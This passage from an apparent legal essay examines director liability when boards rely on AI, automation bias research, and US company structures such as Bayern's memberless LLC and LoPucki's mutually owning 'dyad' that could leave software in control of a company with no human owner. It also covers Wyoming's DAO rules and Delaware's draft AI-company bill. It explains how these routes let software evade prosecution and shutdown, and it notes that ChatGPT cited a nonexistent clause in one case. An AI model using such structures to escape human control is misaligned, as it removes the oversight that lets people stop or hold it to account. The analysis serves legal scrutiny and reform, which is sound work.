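Justice Lee wanted every director to exercise informed judgment, but in this case seven directors who had not been properly informed escaped liability because they could rely on their managers. A director of an AI-run company would want the same protection if an AI manager failed to mention a risk.

### Relying on software instead of people

Bell doubts that the protection extends that far. Australia's Corporations Act lets directors delegate to persons, so in Bell's view they have no power to delegate to an AI system. Directors who delegate to a human remain responsible for what the human does, unless they had reasonable grounds to believe that the delegate was reliable and competent and would act properly.

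A separate provision presumes that a director acted reasonably in relying on information or advice from an employee, a professional adviser or another director, if the director assessed it independently. Bell asks how anyone could independently assess an AI system's advice without knowing what data it used or how it reached its conclusion.

These rules leave a gap, because a board could delegate purchasing to an employee who then has an AI system do all of it. Bell asks whether this would really be a delegation to the AI, and whether the employee needs to be competent at purchasing, at using AI or at both. He leaves these questions open because he is a sitting judge and might have to decide such a case.

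Directors have one more defence, the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess an honest and informed decision that the director rationally believed was best for the company. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted an AI system's recommendation could use it, because the director must personally have some arguable reasoning for the belief. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue more broadly that courts defer to boards on the assumption that humans made the decisions, even though algorithms increasingly shape and sometimes effectively determine those decisions.

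Directors who avoid AI may also be at risk. Bell cites the legal scholar O'Malley, who argues that courts will increasingly ask whether a board used every AI tool that could have improved its information. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) similarly expects that directors will find it harder to excuse missing a risk that the available tools could have found. If both predictions are right, a careful director will have to consult an AI system and be able to explain why its answer was correct.

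Cassim, a company law researcher, proposes a clearer rule in *AI Has Arrived in South Africa's Boardrooms* (allAfrica, 2026). Directors could delegate to systems that do administrative work, and perhaps to systems that make recommendations, if they supervise those systems properly, but not to systems that decide and act without constant human input. This would rule out much of what Helen's AI system does in the garden furniture company, such as signing contracts and hiring staff. South African law currently has no such rule, and a company that followed one strictly would lose most of the savings that make an AI manager attractive.

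### Directors who took ChatGPT's advice

In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, which the New South Wales Supreme Court decided in July 2026, two company directors had got into serious trouble by following an AI system's advice. Lanmar, a defence consulting firm with about 40 employees, had three directors, who each controlled a third of the shares. In early 2025 two of them, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, decided that the other, Drew Landes, wasn't contributing enough, and asked ChatGPT what to do.

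Cole and Cooper, in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, describe the plan ChatGPT generated, which was titled "HR problem resolution" and treated Landes as a problem employee, although he was a director and part-owner. The plan included the option of diverting business to companies he had no part in, and it ended with him as little more than a passive shareholder. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, adds that ChatGPT cited a clause of the company's constitution that did not exist.

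Drebber and O'Connor spent months pushing Landes out. They hired staff without him, demanded that he hand over the accounting and payroll system, kept him out of a bid for a large naval contract and told the company's bankers not to speak to him. According to TheLawyerMag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, Landes replied in writing that he was a director and not staff, but they carried on.

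The court held that this was oppression, the term in Australian law for conduct that treats a shareholder unfairly. Drebber and O'Connor had shut Landes out of management without giving him a reasonable way to withdraw his money, and had stopped paying dividends. Neither side had produced a reliable valuation of the shares, so Justice Black could not order the two to buy him out. He instead appointed a receiver to sell all the company's shares.

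Justice Black also wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on company law. This explains how the two men went wrong, but the case sets no rule about using AI. Their treatment of Landes would still have been oppressive if a human consultant had suggested it or they had thought of it themselves. Cole and Cooper suggest that a lawyer might have saved them by advising them to make a reasonable offer for Landes's shares.

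The case is useful here because the error was easy to catch. The plan rested on a false premise about Drebber and O'Connor's own company. They knew that Landes was a director, and he reminded them. They also had the power to stop at any point and a great deal to lose.

A Delaware case the same year, *Fortis Advisors v Krafton*, looks similar, but the chief executive involved was probably looking for a different answer from the one his lawyers had given, more than he was trusting AI. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio did well. Bell recounts that Krafton's chief executive came to think this a bad deal. The company's lawyers rightly warned that dismissing key staff would not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. He then turned to ChatGPT, followed almost all of its recommendations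 and later deleted the logs. The court found that Krafton had breached the agreement.

### How many directors use AI

Surveys suggest that AI is now common in board work and that formal rules for it are much rarer. In a 2025 PwC survey of 638 directors in the United States, which Bell cites, 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight work. An OnBoard survey the same year found much higher individual use, with 69% of more than 500 board professionals around the world having used AI for board work in the previous six months, according to Shadow AI Watch. Both figures can be right if many directors use AI privately while their boards have no official role for it, which is the situation that worried Justice Lee.

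A third 2025 survey, by Diligent and Corporate Board Member, found a similar gap. Half of the responding directors of US public companies used generative AI to prepare for meetings, but only 22% of boards had a formal policy on AI governance or ethics. The gap has lasted into 2026. Jørgensen cites a July finding by Deloitte that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised the use of AI in board activities.

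In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with humans (Birchall, *Bots in the boardroom*, 2026). Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes, but that some had reportedly used it to break a stalemate. If evenly split directors agree to follow the AI's answer, that answer is in effect the deciding vote, and the minutes may record only that the board made the decision.

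OnBoard, Diligent and Board Intelligence all sell software to boards, so they have an interest in showing that AI is popular, and their respondents may be keener on technology than most directors. A bigger limitation is that their figures don't show whether directors still read the board papers. Directors count as users if they read the accounts and then ask an AI system to look for anomalies, which is more than *Healey* requires, but also if they read only an AI summary, which is less.

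### Whether a human can check the work

Directors may read everything and still miss problems. Experiments have found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even in trained professionals.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT that the doctors were free to ignore. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course in using AI. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other group.

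In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the system's ratings themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the supposed AI was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

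The effect is also much older than modern AI. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that flagged events. When the computer failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% on the same events for students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves.

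Other evidence is less discouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, in which people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. Part of what looks like trust in machines may therefore be trust in advice of any kind. This is only limited reassurance, because directors must also check human managers, and the Weavering directors failed to do so even though no software was involved.

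None of these experiments involved company directors, who usually have days to consider a decision and can ask for more information. But the researchers planted far more errors than a good AI system would make. A director who has approved several hundred sound decisions in a row has had almost no practice at spotting a bad one, and has good reason to expect the next one to be sound.

Suppose Helen, a conscientious director, reads 20 randomly chosen decisions every working day, or 100 a week, and recognises half of the bad ones she sees. If one decision in 100 is bad, her chance of catching at least one in a given week is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, so she will probably discover the problem within a month. If one decision in 10,000 is bad, her weekly chance is about 0.5%. Reading samples is therefore a good way to find a widespread fault, such as a hiring system that rejects everyone over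 forty. It is very unlikely to catch a single ruinous contract, so Helen also needs a limit on what the system can sign without her approval.

Ben Green made a more general case against relying on human checkers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse because the presence of a human makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works.

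Green was writing about governments and much weaker systems, but his second point applies directly to the human director. A supplier or a bank may deal more confidently with Helen's company because the register lists a verified human. If she can't really check the system, their confidence is misplaced, and they might have been more careful if the register had listed no one.

### Taking the blame

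In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared a person in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that in a highly automated system the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take control in a situation they did not understand.

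In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona after its software failed to identify her properly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that nearly always worked.

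On this view, a natural-person requirement could do more harm than good, because it would give every AI-run company a person to blame while the owner who chose the system and the firm that built it avoided blame. Crowshaw's convictions for dealings he knew nothing about fit this pattern, although he had willingly sold the use of his name.

The usual reply is that liability gives directors a motive to look at what the company is doing. Bell quotes an old American principle, adopted by Australian judges, that directors who "shut their eyes to corporate misconduct" cannot plead that they never saw it. A director who knows this has a reason to ask questions before anything goes wrong, to demand records and limits, and to refuse a job that offers neither.

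Experiments give the reply some support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of this kind when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in an earlier study of 25 professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. Liability may therefore have more effect on directors who already take the job seriously than on those who took it for the fee.

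The threat of liability also can't give people the ability to prevent harm. It makes sense for people who already have that ability. The Uber driver could have put the phone down, and the Weavering directors could have asked who was on the other side of the swaps. But a director whose AI system makes 10,000 decisions a week, and who can't limit or interrupt it, could be terrified of liability and still catch almost none of its mistakes.

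However, if courts regularly ordered figurehead directors to pay damages, somebody might still take the role for £50,000 instead of £50, with the company buying insurance against the damages. A profitable AI-run company could treat this as an ordinary business expense, and the director would be no better informed than Crowshaw was. Disqualification and prison give directors a much stronger motive to check what the company is doing, because they can't pass those penalties on to an insurer. But a ban matters little to someone who has only one directorship and no plans for another, and prison normally requires proof of a crime.

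## United States: the limited liability company as a way round the rule

American states write their own company laws, and a business can register in one state and operate in the others. In Delaware, the most popular choice, section 141(b) of the *General Corporation Law* requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, whereas the UK requires at least one human on each board. California and Nevada have the same rule as Delaware, according to the legal blog post *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and Nevada's directors must also be at least 18.

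A Delaware LLC needs neither a board nor a human manager. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, points out that the state's LLC statute defines a "person" to include artificial entities, so one company can own or manage another. Lawyers have set companies up this way for decades. Delaware also lets an LLC's operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, remove most of the duties its managers would otherwise owe.

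An AI system still can't be the manager, because it isn't a legal person. But the owners can sign an operating agreement that binds the company to the software's decisions, so the company needs no human intermediary between the software and the owners.

### Officers and missing boards

Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but apparently not its officers. Section 142 of the Delaware Code leaves officers' titles and duties to the bylaws or the board, and does not contain the words "natural person". It does call the holder of an office a "person", so on its wording a company could perhaps be treasurer, but an AI system could not. Excluding AI systems makes little practical difference, because a corporation doesn't dissolve if it fails to elect officers, and software can do an officer's work while the office stays empty.

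Delaware's section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen outside experts. An AI system is none of these, but the firm that supplies it is a legal person. A director who bought an AI service from a reputable supplier could argue that the supplier was the expert. That argument might avoid the difficulty Bell saw in Australian law.

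A corporation may even be able to do without directors. Section 141(a) requires a board to manage the business "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it. LoPucki tested this by forming a real company, BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate that gave it no board and made BA 230 LLC its manager. Delaware accepted the filing. LoPucki concludes that no natural person has to take part in managing a Delaware corporation, and finds a similar exception in the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws, which lets shareholders agree to abolish the board.

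The wording of section 141(a) and the views of several other scholars support this conclusion, but LoPucki cites no court decision on a company like BA 230. When a state office accepts a form, it doesn't rule on whether the arrangement is valid. If the conclusion is right, section 141(b) controls who may sit on a board but doesn't guarantee that there will be one.

### Bayern's company without members

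If one company manages another and a third owns them both, a human normally owns the third. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that this human can leave. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) sets out the method in four steps.

1. A human founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to act as a particular piece of software determines.
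3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it runs on, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC is still a legal person. The software decides how the company uses its powers, and no owner remains to overrule it. The software doesn't have to be intelligent, and one of Bayern's examples is a program that brokers online storage. The program would need a way to hire a lawyer, though, because a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit can lose by default.

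For an AI-run company today, the third step is harder than it looks, because a founder can't give the LLC one of the strongest models. The laboratories that make those models sell access to them but not copies, so the LLC would be a customer whose supplier could cut it off. The LLC could instead own a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are only some months behind the strongest models. The LLC would then need only computing power, which it could rent from many suppliers.

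Lawyers have argued mainly about the fourth step. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted in some form, dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern argues that the founder can change this rule in advance. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not alter, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. The official comment also describes every ground for dissolution, except dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators, as a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise.

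Some state laws are more accommodating. Virginia allows an LLC to begin with no members and sets no default deadline for finding a new one after the last member leaves. North Carolina has dropped its requirement of at least one initial member. But New York's statute dissolves an LLC that has no members, with some exceptions. Legislators had more ordinary situations in mind, such as a lawyer who registers a company and holds it until a client needs one.

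Even after dissolution, an LLC continues to exist while somebody settles its debts and sells its assets, which can take years. Bayern suggests that software could control this process too.

### Two companies that own each other

A founder can avoid the 90-day rule by forming two LLCs, A and B, with operating agreements that defer to the same software. A admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each LLC is then the other's only member, so neither is memberless, but no human owns any part of either.

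LoPucki calls the pair a "dyad" and accepts that it probably works in nearly every state, though he finds Bayern's claims about memberless companies questionable. Corporate law restricts voting in similar arrangements. In Delaware, if one corporation holds a majority of another's voting shares, the second can't vote any shares it owns in the first, because managers could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in power. LLC statutes generally have no such rule, and A and B wouldn't need to vote anyway, since their operating agreements already require them to follow the software.

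Bayern also describes a company with many human members who have no practical power over it. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to agree before the company can make a new decision or change the agreement. The founder also pays 20 of them a little more to vote against everything. Eleven refusals are enough to block any change, so the software stays in control even if the other 980 members all want to stop it. In a post on Oxford's law faculty blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

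A human member makes very little difference to who controls an LLC if that person cannot change the operating agreement or stop the software. Bayern calls such members "powerless figureheads", and a law requiring every LLC to have a human member would still allow them. To prevent this, a legislature would have to require that some human have one of those powers.

### Whether a court would accept it

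Matthew Scherer, the main critic of the method, argued in blog posts and in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not allow it. As Bayern recounts it, the argument relies partly on how the statutes define an LLC. New York's statute defines one as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member would no longer be an LLC. The same statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in charge. The broader objection is that reading these laws literally leads to an absurd result, which courts try to avoid.

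Bayern has good answers to the points about wording. New York's definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the statute provides for LLCs that temporarily have no members. The pronouns are weak evidence, because companies have managed New York LLCs for decades and legislators often write "his or her" in provisions that plainly cover companies too.

The argument about absurdity is harder to settle. Bayern replies that a judge would face the question only after the company had been doing business for some time. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that a robot controls the company. It isn't clear what legal wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the company. It is usually a member who asks for dissolution, and this company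 has no members.

This is a convincing reason to expect courts to leave a harmless company alone, but it is less convincing when the company has hurt somebody. If the company's bank account was empty and its founder had withdrawn the week before, a judge facing an injured claimant would have a strong motive to find that the founder never really left, or that the 90-day rule applied after all. The method only has to work in one state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company is registered to questions about its internal governance, so a founder can register in the most permissive state and operate elsewhere.

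No memberless LLC run by an AI system appears to be publicly known, and no court appears to have ruled on one. Bayern wrote in 2019 of waiting to see such companies in practice. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) still said only that a corporation run by AI agents "might be possible". It also notes that some states' laws against AI personhood do not settle whether something that isn't a person may run a company. The lack of known examples is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the uniform act does not require founders to file their operating agreements. A state official could process the paperwork for such a company without noticing anything odd.

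### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki thinks that the method probably works in some form and that this is dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* defines its subject narrowly, as companies run by software that makes the decisions without human participation and that humans can no longer modify. Andon Market would not count, because people at Andon Labs can overrule Luna and change its instructions.

Software can steal data and demand a ransom without a company, but it can't easily spend the money, because it can't lease a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheats it. A company gives it an identity that lets it do these things. The software could also pretend to be human, but someone could always discover the lie, whereas a company that hires people to attend its meetings looks like any other company.

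Bayern's earlier work had argued that this adds little to the danger, since software can already do as much with the help of one willing human. LoPucki replies that the human makes a difference, because almost anyone would refuse to go beyond some point and software might not. The government can threaten a person with prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure too. A person is also much harder to copy. Forming a company can cost as little as $70, so software could set up duplicates in many places. If ten jurisdictions each had a 90% chance of banning such companies, software with a company in all ten would keep one on average. If the decisions were independent, it would have about a 65% chance of keeping at least one.

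The point about prison is the most important one for natural-person requirements. A human director may know little about the company and do little to check it, but a prosecutor can still charge them. Once the founder has left a memberless company, there is nobody to charge. LoPucki expects some founders to choose the method to avoid prosecution, because prosecutors may struggle to prove that a founder who set only a general goal, such as making money, intended a crime that the software later committed.

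But most founders have a good reason not to use this method. A founder who withdraws gives up ownership, and with it the right to the profits and the power to step in if the software starts losing money. Founders can keep both by staying on as owners and letting the software run the business. LoPucki notes that the software could be programmed to pay its surplus to the founder, but the founder would have to rely on it to keep paying. The method is therefore likely to appeal mostly to criminals, people with a cause to fund after their death, and the curious. The economy-wide drift that worries Kulveit and colleagues could happen entirely through companies that have human owners.

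Requiring directors to be natural persons might not prevent software from controlling a corporation either. LoPucki observes that a company under software control could own the shares of an ordinary corporation, elect human directors, tell them what to do and replace any who refused. Such a company could hire obedient directors cheaply, as the trade in nominee directors shows.

LoPucki doubts that legislatures will fix any of this, because they sell company registrations and compete for customers. In 2005 more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from this business. A state that banned AI control would lose registrations to states that allowed it, and the companies could keep operating where they always had. An effective reform would have to regulate the most capable AI directly, ban software from controlling companies, make every company disclose the humans who own it, and trace money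 as it moves across borders.

LoPucki cited an estimate that an earlier version of a federal disclosure bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. An experiment that LoPucki describes suggests that firms that set up companies for clients often fail to check who those clients are. Researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 of these firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

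### The case for giving AI a company

In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science*, Gervais and Nay (2023) start from the same gap in LLC law but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the legal system is more ready for AI agents than many people think, and that putting an AI system inside a company could make it behave better because the law would have a definite target. They would also build knowledge of the law into AI systems and train other systems to check compliance. Nay has since co-written Delaware's proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Company, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

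In a newspaper article on the same subject, Gervais and Nay point out that an LLC can lose its members by accident, for example if all the partners die. A court could order an AI-run LLC to pay damages or to stop doing something, as it could with any other LLC. They add that business partners usually insist on liability insurance, so an AI system responsible for keeping the company insured would have an incentive to understand and obey the law.

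Insurance could protect suppliers and customers quite well, because they can refuse to deal with an uninsured company. It would do less for a stranger whom the company injures, unless the law made insurance compulsory. A court order to stop would also be harder to enforce against a company that no person runs. When an ordinary company defies a court, the judge can fine or jail the people who run it. Here the judge would have to turn to the company's bank, or to whoever runs the computers it uses, and either might be abroad.

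These problems are much smaller if the company has a human owner within the court's reach. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal form, the "A-corp", that humans would own and AI systems would run. The proposal is partly meant to help people harmed by an AI agent find out which human is behind it. Agents are so easy to copy that it can be hard to tell even which one did the harm. An A-corp would be a legal person with a registered identity and a human owner, and the injured person could sue it.

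### Wyoming's rule on human control

Wyoming was early to provide for management by software in its company law. Its 2021 statute covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that typically pool money and make decisions through programs called smart contracts. Smart contracts run on a blockchain, a shared record kept on many computers, and carry out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. According to the Wyoming Legislature's summary of the law, *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021), a DAO can register as a special type of LLC that smart contracts manage "in whole or in part".

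The original law let a founder choose between a "member managed" and an "algorithmically managed" company. An algorithmically managed company could form only if its smart contracts could be changed later. In 2022 the state abolished the two categories and strengthened human control. Under the Wyoming Statutes' *Management* section, the members now manage the company, either alone or together with its smart contracts, and every smart contract that a DAO uses must be open to modification. Under the *Dissolution* section, the company dissolves if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". It also dissolves if all its members withdraw, which rules out the last of Bayern's four steps.

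This kind of rule is better than section 141(b) at keeping a company under human control, because it tests whether a human controls the company, not just whether one holds a seat. The company with 1,000 powerless members would probably fail the test. The two companies that own each other would arguably fail too, since each has a member but no natural person controls either.

The rule is weaker in practice. The dissolution section doesn't explain what counts as control, so a court would have to decide whether a member has control if they could rewrite the software but never look at it. It is also unclear whether anyone checks. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Statement of Intent to Dissolve* has a box for a company to tick when no natural person controls it any longer, but by then there may be no human left to fill in the form. The Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*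 (2022), the bill that became the 2022 act, let any interested party ask a court to dissolve such a company, but this helps only if that party has found out that no natural person controls it.

Outsiders can't learn much from the public filings. A DAO must have a registered agent in Wyoming to accept lawsuits and other legal papers on its behalf. The agent has no part in running the company and is often a firm that does the same for thousands of others. The DAO must also give the state a public identifier for its smart contracts, and the state can dissolve it if it doesn't do so within 30 days. Neither the agent's name nor the identifier shows which natural person is supposed to be in control.

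A founder can also avoid the control rule by not registering as a DAO. Wyoming's ordinary LLC statute derives from the same uniform act that Bayern's method relies on.

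## Delaware and Argentina: bills for companies with no human manager

Delaware officials have drafted a bill that would create a type of company whose manager must be an AI agent. The draft of 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), calls it the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AIC would be a legal person with one owner, called its member. At first, AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which officials let selected firms test something under supervision, often with exemptions from the usual rules.

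The project began with a resolution that asked Delaware's AI Commission to write a bill by January 2026. According to Delaware News, State Senator Stephanie Hansen, a member of the commission, said it would let Delaware test AI agents in corporate governance ahead of other states. The principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do, including filing and defending lawsuits. When the reporter asked whether one could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he didn't think a company would do that in the real world. Banking is the only line of business the draft rules out.

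### A manager that has to be software

Section 81-102 defines the manager as the AI agent the member has chosen to run the company. The bill defines an AI agent as a software system that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company's public certificate of formation must state that an AI agent manages it, and the company's name must include "AIC" or the phrase it abbreviates.

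A human could manage the company only temporarily. If the AIC lost its agent, perhaps because a supplier withdrew the model, section 81-301 would require the member to appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. After 30 days without an agent, a creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary of State (who oversees company registration) could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve the company, although the court could choose a milder remedy. This reverses the natural-person requirement in the state's corporation law, because the court could dissolve an AIC for leaving a human in charge too long.

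The draft's definition of an AI agent could leave a company without a manager if its member supervises the software closely. If the member reads every contract before the agent signs it, the software arguably works under routine human supervision and so falls outside the definition. A court could avoid this result by reading the definition as referring to what the software can do, not how the member uses it.

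The draft also leaves it unclear whether the member could insist on approving large contracts, though one more sentence would settle the question. The agent must follow the operating agreement, which suggests that the member could write in a spending limit. But the agreement can't vary anything in section 81-301, which gives the agent management of the business.

The draft deals better with Jain's objection that an AI director can't have the state of mind some offences require. Under section 81-103, a court would presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its own acts and the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. A supplier cheated by the agent therefore wouldn't need to prove what went on inside the model. These presumptions don't apply to the member.

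### The humans who remain

The member has the most power over an AIC. It chooses the agent, provides the money, can see any of the company's records and can dissolve the company at any time. Section 81-102 lets the member be a living human or a Delaware business entity, such as a corporation or an LLC, and press coverage has generally repeated this.

In the sandbox, however, the member could not be human. Under section 8005, only entities can apply, and a successful applicant must serve as the AIC's sole member. Section 8001 defines "entity" to exclude individuals. Anyone who wanted an AIC would first have to form another company to own it.

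The member representative must be human. The member designates this person to act on its behalf, and the company must give the person's name and contact details to its registered agent. By taking the job, the representative agrees that Delaware courts have jurisdiction over them in cases about the company. The draft does not require the representative to supervise or understand the AI agent, and does not make them personally liable for what it does.

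Each application must also name an individual as the point of contact with the state and disclose any criminal convictions of that person and the applicant's other key staff. The point of contact could presumably also be the member representative.

The strictest rule about where a human must be applies to the registered agent, which must have a human officer, director or managing agent generally present at its office during business hours. It can't work through a virtual office and must represent more than 50 entities that aren't AICs, so the owners of AI-run companies can't easily set up their own registered agent. But the person in the office only forwards legal papers and has no right to see the company's records.

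### Whether an AI-managed LLC could be the member

An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, presumably because the drafters wanted to prevent chains of AI-run companies. But a Delaware LLC can be the member, and the draft has no rule about who must own or manage that LLC. As Bayern and LoPucki argue, an LLC's operating agreement can commit it to follow software. So the draft's wording would allow an LLC run by an AI system to own an AIC run by the same system or another one.

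The AIC would dissolve if it had no member, so a founder couldn't just leave it. But the founder could make an LLC the member and then leave the LLC. In LoPucki's dyad, two LLCs own each other, and either one would meet the draft's definition of a member.

The sandbox committee could refuse such an applicant. It can request any information and add requirements, and somebody has to swear to the contents of the application. The committee would probably reject an applicant that admitted to having no human in charge, but it might accept one that hired a figurehead as point of contact and member representative, because the listed questions cover the applicant's history, plans and risks, but not who controls it. Wyoming's rule for DAOs, which dissolves a company that no natural person controls, would close most of this gap if the drafters applied it to the member.

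### Getting in and being shut down

The committee would have ten voting members: the Secretary of State (as chair), the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the head of the AI Commission, four appointees of the governor and two appointees of the Secretary of State. Approval would take six votes. The Secretary of State or a designee would also run the sandbox day to day, and the Secretary would set each company's minimum capital.

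The committee would normally decide within 30 days of receiving an application, but could extend the deadline. Nobody could appeal against its decision. The application would have to describe the risks to trading partners and the public, how the test would work and how it would end. Thirty days is little time to examine an AI system that will run a company, so the committee would depend heavily on what applicants told it.

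Applicants must swear that they have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the AI agent, and describe how they would stop it in an emergency. This rule is better than anything in the UK's Companies Act or Delaware's corporation law, neither of which requires that anybody be able to stop an AI system that runs a company. But applicants only have to swear that they have this ability, and nobody has to test the off switch or name the person who would use it.

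The member must also run the AIC if the agent is gone and meet any commitments to trading partners that outlast the test, or find someone else to do so. A member with experienced staff could probably do this, but a shell company with no employees could not.

The administrator could suspend or expel a participant immediately on reasonable grounds, including a suspected crime, an activity outside the approved plan or harm to the state's residents. The participant could appeal only to the committee. This would give the state plenty of legal power, but its order would stop an agent running on rented computers only if the member could turn the agent off.

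Participants could also ask for exemptions from provisions of the Delaware Code, regulations and licensing rules. The agency that enforces a rule could veto any exemption from it. Criminal law, consumer protection law and civil damages would still apply. Two members of the state's AI committee told Spotlight Delaware they couldn't foresee which exemptions companies would want.

The exemptions could affect other Delaware laws that require a natural person. According to Morrison Foerster, a law in force since April 2026 bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding licences as nurses or physicians. An applicant could include that law in its list of requested exemptions. The responsible agency would almost certainly refuse, but the draft leaves the decision to the agency and does not prohibit exemptions from any human-only rule.

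A little-noticed restriction in section 8007 allows a company to test its product only with counterparties, which section 8001 defines as entities, a term that again excludes individuals. Read literally, these sections would let an AIC sell to a hotel but not to a guest. That would keep shops like Andon Market out of the sandbox and protect ordinary consumers quite well. The drafters may not have intended this, because another provision refers to complaints about consumer protection.

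Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, when the test ends, how to complain, and that the state doesn't endorse it. A counterparty that went ahead would accept the Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes. Someone who was injured by the company but had never dealt with it would not have received these disclosures.

The AI agent would have to keep a signed record of every action it took, which the administrator could inspect but the public could not. Quinn points out that under the draft, many of the records companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports would be optional, so a supplier deciding whether to trust an AIC might have no way to learn of earlier complaints.

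Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it.

### What the owner could lose

The member gets limited liability in exchange for keeping the company adequately capitalised. An AIC must be able to carry on as a going concern, pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its kind of business. It must also pass two numerical tests:

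$$A > L + M \quad \text{and} \quad C \geq M$$

Here A is the company's total assets, L its total liabilities, C its cash and cash equivalents, and M the minimum capital that the Secretary of State sets. L includes contingent liabilities, such as a lawsuit the company might lose. The draft gives no figure for M.

Suppose Helen moves her garden furniture business to Delaware and sells only to hotels. She forms Helen LLC, which becomes the member of an AIC. If M is $100,000 and the AIC owes its suppliers $250,000, the AIC must hold more than $350,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash.

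Under section 81-303, Helen LLC isn't liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. A court also can't hold it liable on the ground that the AIC was its instrument or agent, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. But the member is liable if it "used the AIC" to commit fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to cover people who should have known that their conduct was of a prohibited kind.

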